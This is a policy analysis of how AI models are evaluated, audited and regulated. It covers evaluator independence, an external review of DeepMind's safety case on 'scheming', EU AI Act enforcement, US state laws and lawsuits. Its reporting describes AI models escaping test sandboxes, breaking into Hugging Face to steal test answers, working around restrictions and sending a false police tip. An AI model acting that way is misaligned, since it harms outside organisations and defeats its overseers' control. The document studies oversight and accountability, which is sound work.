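Sunbird AI in Uganda and a group of South African universities were the two teams with high independence. Sunbird used a foundation grant, and the universities used their own hardware and paid cloud services. Both teams tested models they had trained or adapted themselves, so neither needed permission from a large AI company. Their example shows that evaluators can work independently on a small budget, but it gives little evidence about whether they could do so if the model's owner objected.

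The study also covers three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten members, producing 29 records. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. For the third exercise, in July 2025, Kenya built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scores differed from human reviewers' scores in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. In most categories, the automated scorers did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring.

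Canada has no record of running models in any exercise either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The main language tests in the second exercise used two models that anyone can download, so no developer could have withdrawn them. Kenya still depended on the leading institute. A forum can therefore be independent of the developer while some of its members depend on another member in the same way.

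The researchers conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself bring authority over it. Their evidence supports this, with some limits. The twelve projects are those with enough public documentation, so they are not a representative sample. A role that a report doesn't mention may still have existed, and Canada or Kenya may have chosen to specialise. The researchers also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link between independence and control of resources is partly true by definition. Design authority alone never raised a project's independence above partial, which is a more informative finding.

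### What a full audit would require

Brundage and colleagues propose a system closer to financial auditing. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security against confidential evidence, including records of how the company makes decisions and uses models internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

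Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. The companies closest to the frontier should soon reach level 2, which requires more confidential information. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would need level 4 to rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, so even a good audit today leaves that possibility open.

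To protect the auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

A company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. This makes sense for security, but it makes the audit less useful for coordination, because customers and investors can only act together on a finding they all know about.

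None of the proposal's eight recommended next steps would let an auditor demand entry to a company that refuses, but some would give companies a financial reason to agree. Governments could require audits of the systems they buy, and clearer rules on insurance could push developers towards explicit cover for AI risks. An auditor who cannot see enough could presumably give a lower level of assurance, or none. That would matter to a developer that needs government contracts or insurance, but one with other customers could ignore it unless a regulator that can demand documents, such as the European Commission, took up the matter.

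### Reviewing a safety case from outside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and the company's tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

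In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case without being invited to look inside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months altogether. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

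The reviewers still found real problems. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini had done poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

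But they spent much of their time reconstructing information DeepMind may already have had. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They never saw a formal analysis of the hazards, if DeepMind had one. They also could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

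They advise that a developer with legitimate reasons to withhold evidence should say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Readers could then at least tell whether the developer is withholding evidence or has none.

Barrett and colleagues add that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early on and asked for what was missing. Rejection is the natural response when a company refuses to supply evidence, but it only has force if the company needs the reviewers' approval. Anadarko could not drill until the Bureau of Land Management was satisfied, whereas DeepMind needed nothing from these reviewers, whose paper appeared ten months after the date on Gemini's published model description. The reviewers also worried, much as METR did, that public criticism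 might discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all.

### What developers have reason to protect

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary online access can let someone work out a model's hidden characteristics, extract its training data, copy its abilities into a cheaper model or find ways around its safeguards. Deeper access increases the risk to trade secrets and people's private information. A published account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could also help attackers.

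According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two companies is a modest restriction, though it would make companies harder to compare. Having employees watch is more troubling, because staff may speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room.

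Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms, so confidentiality alone cannot justify denying auditors access.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A training method, for instance, may be commercially valuable and also explain why a model behaves badly. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. At present, the developer decides such cases. Someone with no stake in the decision could apply the same grounds for secrecy and would probably publish more.

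### Reasons not to know

A forum cannot obtain information that the developer never collected. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that companies have an incentive to stay ignorant of the harms their systems may cause. A company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about or could have foreseen, so an internal study that finds such a danger may become evidence against the company. The study may also strengthen the case for regulation.

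The main examples are tobacco companies, which knew that smoking was dangerous and commissioned skewed research to argue otherwise, and Facebook, whose internal studies of how Instagram harmed young users became public through a whistleblower. These companies concealed what they knew, but other companies may learn from their example to avoid finding out. After the Facebook disclosures, some researchers feared that the scrutiny would discourage companies from doing such studies or sharing data with outsiders.

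Under strict liability, a company answers for certain harms regardless of what it knew, so it gains less by not investigating. A legal duty to assess and document a system also reduces the benefit of ignorance, because failing to investigate is itself a breach. However, Metcalf and colleagues warn that the developer still does most of the documenting and can choose which consequences to record.

AI developers investigate some of their models' failures and publish some of what they find. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal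 evaluations.

In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. The police had the tip, which had been marked as spam, all that time, but apparently did not know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic came forward.

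Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had made the general point in August, after the first hacking incidents. (Hadfield is also a co-author of the boycott model.) The public knew about those incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and it could not know what else had happened. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but somebody must first know enough to bring a case. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore good evidence that such incidents occur, but we can infer little from it about how often they occur across the industry. The disclosure also brought Anthropic criticism that a less candid competitor would have avoided.

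California's reporting law would not have covered the July hack of Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and that the catastrophic risk must come from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law presumably would not cover a false police tip that injured nobody either.

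## What regulators can compel a developer to do

OpenAI could have dismissed the Hugging Face investigators at any point. A regulator with statutory powers is harder to turn away, because a developer that refuses to cooperate breaks the law. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, has some of the widest such powers over AI developers, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but according to Tech Policy Press, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026.

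The powers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because of what the Act calls systemic risk, developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's list of such risks includes biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

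### From a question to a fine

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. Member states share enforcement of the rest of the Act, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. A single enforcer provides one interpretation of the rules, which Hadfield and Weingast thought essential, and developers cannot seek a more lenient regulator in another member state.

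The Commission normally begins a case by talking with the developer. In an official answer on its enforcement powers, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The mildest formal power is the request for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a developer has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A developer can ask for more time or object that a question goes beyond what the Commission needs. It remains responsible for any misleading reply its lawyers send.

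The AI Office can examine the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Under the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Implementing Regulation 2026/1755*, evaluators may get the model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They may also inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, specify how fast the model must respond, and make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. This is much of the access that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want, and it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The Commission chooses the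 experts, though the developer may object that one lacks independence or competence.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to bring its documentation and policies into line with the Act. It can require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The only threshold for withdrawal is the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so a developer facing withdrawal would probably dispute whether it met that test. The developer could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

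Developers have procedural rights at this stage, which Article 94 borrows from EU product law (Springlex, 2024). The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give developers at least ten working days to reply. It can move faster in an emergency. Under the July rules, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence indicates a breach.

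Finally, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether the developer broke the Act's main rules, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored a demand for changes. It matters that refusing access can be fined as heavily as breaking the main rules because, as the previous section showed, a developer that is cheating has the most reason to keep evaluators out.

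Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, but the developer's own staff cannot. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal is slightly risky.

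The Commission's strongest power, ordering a model off the market, depends partly on other people acting on its judgment. If a developer ignores the order, the Act's main response is another fine. A company that runs its model on American servers could in theory pay and carry on, at least for a while. But European businesses would probably hesitate to build products on a model under such an order, and so would banks and cloud companies with European operations.

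### Who can raise an alarm

The Commission can start a case by itself, but others can also ask it to act. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer, and the Commission opened a complaints channel for them two days before its powers began. National authorities can ask the Commission to act when they need its help with their own cases. Ordinary people have no clear way to complain. The Future of Life Institute thinks they may be able to complain about a model to a national authority, which would have to take the complaint into account, but nobody has tested this reading of the Act.

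Article 90 allows a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. *Implementing Regulation 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires a majority of the members to support an alert, or 31 votes when every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can pause this deadline by asking for more information, and it can close the alert without acting.

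The panel's members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They are less independent of the Commission, which appoints them for two years at a time and helps run their secretariat. The rules provide pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Members need the support of a third of the panel to request a developer's documents, and the AI Office can refuse the request. The rules also don't expressly require anyone to publish an alert. A private alert can inform the AI Office, but it cannot become common knowledge among the developer's customers or staff, and the AI Office would face few consequences for shelving it.

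The panel has had little time to do any of this. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reported the panel's appointment in June, and the panel first met in person on November 23, at its second regular meeting.

### The summer break-ins

The Commission's first serious case arose from events just before its powers began. According to The Next Web, the attack on Hugging Face involved two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet from the test environment, then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

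Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on October 9 that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name them. The questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

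OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests for information, which had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

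By December 6, about five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had used only the mildest of its formal powers in this case, a request for information. It could still do more than the outside investigators could in July, because it chose its own questions and could fine OpenAI for a false answer. But as the consultancy Nemko Digital points out, a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. There is also no public sign yet that the Commission has demanded access to the models involved.

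### Does the Act cover a test?

The two companies have a serious legal argument, because the Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research, a description that hardly fits a developer's main commercial model. Article 2(8) is more useful to the companies, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024), similarly excludes models that a developer uses only for "research, development and prototyping" before it starts to sell them. The Act regulates products,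 and on this reading a model still in the laboratory does not yet count as one.

The Commission can answer that, under Recital 97, the exemption ends once a developer places the model on the market. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its developer had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and a dangerous internal test could be evidence that it had done this badly. People familiar with the Commission's plans made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is harder to make for a model still in development, but it has some support, because a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it is building will be capable enough to fall into the systemic-risk class. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

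Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Commission could argue that a test met this description once the model entered another company's computers. The companies could reply that they never intended a real-world test, and that the phrase covers planned trials rather than accidents. Both readings are plausible. For the company that was hacked, the test certainly took place in the real world, but courts will have to interpret the Act's wording, which was written with product trials in mind.

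OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. When the attack on Hugging Face happened that month, developers already had duties, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for something that happened after that date, such as a continuing failure to fix the problem or a misleading answer to the October requests.

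According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, developers fall within the EU AI Act only when they place a model on the EU market, directly or inside another product. If the research exemption is broad, any developer could use its most dangerous model internally for months, and the Commission could not act until the developer put the model on the EU market. METR's complaint that testing comes too late would then apply to the law as well.

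### California, New York and Washington

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Two states have passed their own laws, but both are much weaker.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding, although they still decide what to promise. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It thus explicitly covers internal use, a stage of development whose coverage is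 disputed in Europe, but its definition of an incident is too narrow to include the Hugging Face attack.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The bill the legislature originally passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version Hochul negotiated dropped the ban and cut the penalties by 90 percent.

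In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Neither law gives an official the power to test a model or order it off the market.

Fines look different once we set them against what a developer earns. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, which gives these maximums:

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Against revenue of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
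| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $390 million |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.008 percent, or about 40 minutes of revenue |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.023 percent at most, or about two hours of revenue |

A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, so the real totals might be higher. But if a developer stood to gain a billion dollars from launching early, California would have to prove a thousand violations to take that gain away. Even the EU's maximum would cover less than half of it. (A fine that the Commission imposed in 2027 would presumably use 2026 revenue, which is much larger.)

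An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer far more than the fine. If a fifth of the $13 billion came from the EU, or $2.6 billion a year, eight weeks off the market would cost the developer about $400 million. That is slightly more than the largest possible fine, and customers who moved to a competitor might not return.

The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would override state regulation of AI development.

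An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Undoing one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. But the threat of a federal challenge may still weaken state laws. A state attorney general who brings the first case under SB 53 would risk a fight with the federal government over the whole statute, for a penalty of perhaps $1 million. Developers also have some reason to do the minimum until they know whether the law will last.

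### Powers on paper and powers in use

A regulator needs people who can understand what it is entitled to see. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, and many of them do work other than supervising advanced models, such as promoting AI in European industry. The developers the office supervises employ thousands and pay far more.

The office has asked outside experts for advice on embedded evaluations. According to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre have been testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so testing them builds experience without requiring a developer's permission. It doesn't show that the Commission could examine a closed model if the developer resisted.

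The Commission may also have trouble finding experts to appoint. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but most people who have evaluated the best closed models did so under an agreement with the developer. The July rules do not ban such people outright, so the Commission will have to choose between experts with recent ties to the industry and experts with less experience of its models.

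Timing has also been a problem. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes a delay that would matter a good deal in a field where a new model can be out of date within half a year. The procedural rules give the Commission plenty of time to impose a fine, but they don't keep its findings relevant. It has five years, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

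A contested case might take about two years, judging by one under an older EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. If the AI cases went at that speed, a decision on the summer break-ins would come around the end of 2028, and both developers would probably have replaced the models several times by then.

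The X case also showed that enforcement can provoke retaliation from a company's home government. American officials condemned the fine as an attack on an American company. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States, along with four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation. Trump had already threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Before fining OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission therefore has to consider that the United States might respond with tariffs on European cars. The Trump administration might defend even a developer it is fighting at home, such as Anthropic, which the Pentagon has acted against.

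Europe also needs the products it regulates. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (July 2026) refers to this dependence in its title. If European governments rely on an American model to find flaws in their networks, an order to withdraw that model would hurt them as well as its developer. A developer could take advantage of this without making a threat, by being slow to offer its newest model in Europe.

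The size of the European market, with about 450 million people, many of them rich, discourages developers from leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Italy, a single country of about 59 million people, is an even better example. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data that spring. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there at the end of March and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

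The Italian episode shows that a regulator can get results quickly when it has a specific demand and is willing to cut off access. But the changes Italy asked for were easy to make, so the episode doesn't prove that a developer would delay a major model or rebuild its test environments to stay in Europe. A developer that left the whole EU would, however, lose its customers there to any competitor that stayed.

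For now the Commission has political support at home. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called in September for pacing frontier AI models, so letting the first large case lapse would be awkward for her. Enforcement is weak when the enforcers lack interest or resources, as happened with New York City's law on audits of hiring software.

### Whether strong powers slow useful work

Companies and many economists object that a regulator with this much power will hold back products that would benefit people. Europe offers some evidence for this. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but users in the EU had to wait until July because the Irish data protection authority wanted more information. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about six months late and blamed the EU's competition rules. Doctors or programmers who would have used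 a better tool in those months lost something by waiting, though the loss was small compared with the losses from delays in approving medicines.

Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people will blame the Commission if it leaves a dangerous model on the market, but few will notice a useful product that never arrived. A mistaken withdrawal would disrupt every hospital and company that had built something on the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is hard on small developers. The €15 million figure applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €30 million in revenue could in principle be fined half of it.

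These are good reasons to be careful with the power to withdraw a model, but they apply much less to the other powers. The Act does not require a developer to get permission before a release, as Anadarko had to before drilling. Answering a request for information takes staff time but doesn't stop anything, and evaluators can study a model while customers go on using it. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, which should protect the start-up, and the heaviest duties apply to only a few developers, most of them with plenty of money for lawyers. The delays to Bard and Apple's features came from privacy and competition law, and the evidence for the cause in Apple's case is mainly the company's own account.

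The objection also leaves out the people harmed when a developer is careless. Hugging Face had no part in planning or running OpenAI's test, but it had to deal with the intrusion. If the Commission's questions lead developers to keep their tests properly cut off from the internet, the work will go a little more slowly, but companies like Hugging Face will be safer.

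## What courts can do, and what keeps cases out of them

Courts have less freedom than regulators to turn down a complaint they think is not worth pursuing. Once somebody with a valid claim sues, a judge has to deal with it and the developer has to respond. If the developer doesn't respond, the judge can rule against it by default.

On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before and says it first heard of the situation that day, but her lawyer accuses it of refusing to act for months. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. By contrast, the outside team that investigated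 the Hugging Face attack had to rely on OpenAI to provide transcripts voluntarily.

Disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, lets each side demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath before the trial. A manager who lies risks prosecution. The developer's lawyers can cross-examine its accusers, which makes a verdict against it harder to dismiss as campaigning. If the developer loses, the court can award money to the injured party (damages) or order the developer to do something or stop doing it (an injunction). A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court and may face fines that grow every day.

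Courts meet the first four of the five conditions better than almost any other forum. But a court can't start a case itself, and most people harmed by an AI system never bring one.

### From an injury to a remedy

Suppose a 52-year-old applies for a job and gets a rejection because screening software marked her down for her age. She could lose her case at any of these points:

| Stage | What she needs | Why AI cases fail here |
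|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | To know that software played a part | Employers rarely tell applicants |
| Reaching a court | No contract that sends the dispute to a private arbitrator | Many terms of use include one |
| Standing | A concrete injury of her own | Courts may not count a risk, or a false label that nobody acted on |
| Motion to dismiss | Enough facts to make the claim plausible | The developer has most of the facts |
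| Disclosure | Time and money | Developers resist handing over trade secrets |
| Expert evidence | A witness whose methods the judge accepts | Experts disagree about how to measure the harm |
| Trial | Proof that the software caused her loss | Companies often settle first |
| Remedy | An order to change the software | Most winners get only money |

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, describe US courts as both the main route to redress for such harms and the main obstacle to it. They blame missing documentation, standing requirements and disputed expert evidence in particular. They wrote just as chatbots were becoming common, and several large lawsuits have since tested their pessimistic view.

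### Facts that the developer holds

In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators sued Google and its subsidiary YouTube, which had flagged their videos as inappropriate and placed them in a restricted mode. This hid the videos from minors and stopped the creators from earning money from them. The creators alleged racial discrimination, free speech violations and false advertising. The court rejected all three claims. It found no evidence that YouTube had discriminated intentionally, and held that the creators had not shown YouTube was acting for the state, as a free speech claim requires. It also held that YouTube's moderation policies were not commercial advertising.

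Lacking inside evidence, the creators pointed to Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its ethical AI team, and argued that Google dismissed her because she had complained about biased filtering tools. The judge answered that the court could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools. The creators could hardly prove that without YouTube's records, and a plaintiff usually gets such records only after persuading a judge that the claim is plausible. Better documentation might have decided the discrimination claim, the most serious of the three, but it would not have saved the speech and advertising claims, which failed on points of law.

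European law offers a way out of this circle. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them, without first proving harm. Ride-hailing drivers used the regulation in a Dutch court to demand data from Uber and its competitor Ola about the drivers' earnings, work assignments and suspensions. They won, as Metcalf and colleagues report, and the companies had to disclose the data and how they used it. When Uber was slow to comply with a later ruling on appeal, a court ordered it in 2023 to pay more than half a million euros in penalties. The drivers then had evidence they could use in further disputes. The United States has no general equivalent of this right to information.

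An American plaintiff can sometimes start a case with a suspicious pattern instead. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's personnel software, and he was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2024 a federal judge accepted that this made automated screening plausible and let the main part of his case go ahead. A year later the judge ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features, which no applicant could have found out alone.

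Chatbots have changed the problem even more, because users have a copy of what the system told them. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). A rejected job applicant has no such record. Families like the Habibs still need OpenAI's internal records to find out what the company knew about the danger, but they can describe the harm in detail when they sue.

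### An injury of one's own

To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could put right. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required the injury to be actual or imminent rather than hypothetical. According to Metcalf and colleagues, two later rulings established that neither fear of harm nor a bare procedural violation is enough.

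*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how the need to prove an injury can block claims. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports containing the label to businesses for 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages for the labels, because a false label that nobody outside the company had seen had not injured them. If an AI system wrongly scored millions of people, most of them could be unable to claim damages for the same reason, at least until somebody used the scores.

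Standing is even harder to establish for people who want a court to prevent a disaster. On November 12, 2026, four campaign groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups ask for an injunction but no damages. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their AI systems. The groups have few internal documents to cite, so they rely heavily on what the companies have published or their executives have said. For example, they cite Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

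The groups chose a California state court, where the federal standing rules don't apply. But since 2004, the state's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its resources to counter the practice it complains about, as long as the spending is not merely for the lawsuit. The four groups will probably need to rely on that ruling. They will also have to show which business practices are unlawful or unfair, and propose an order that is precise enough for a judge to enforce, which "build AI safely" is not.

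Legislatures can lower this barrier by creating specific rights. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and sets a minimum payment for each violation. Facebook settled one such class action for $650 million. Metcalf and colleagues hope that a law on impact assessments could also give the public procedural rights, including the right to challenge a regulator that accepts a poor assessment.

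### Whose expert a judge will believe

Journalists in Germany tested software that scored job applicants' personalities from video interviews. They found that adding a bookcase to the background or changing the tint of the picture noticeably changed the scores. Before letting an expert present such a test to a jury, a US federal judge applies the *Daubert* standard of 1993, considering whether anyone has tested the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field generally accepts it. Metcalf and colleagues fear that evidence about algorithms will often fail this standard, since researchers still disagree about how to measure algorithms' effects.

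This has been less of an obstacle in the lawsuits against social media companies, which also concern products that allegedly harm young users. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that a Los Angeles judge let all but one of the plaintiffs' 11 experts testify, though she barred them from discussing the companies' intentions. The ruling is encouraging for families suing over chatbots, but researchers have studied social media for much longer, and California's state courts apply their own test for experts rather than *Daubert*.

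Even a credible expert may struggle to show that the AI caused the injury. A person who dies by suicide may have had many troubles, and a violent user makes their own choices. In a case over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Metcalf and colleagues discuss causation less than their three barriers, but causation may matter more in the chatbot cases.

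### Joining claims that are too small to bring alone

Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books from two online collections, and in 2024 three authors sued it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A judge allowed them to represent all the rights holders for 482,460 listed books, and Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a book. The lawyers estimated that the case would take 34,382 hours of work in all, worth $27.1 million at their normal rates, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). No author would spend $27 million to recover $3,000, but divided among all the listed books, the work cost about $56 each.

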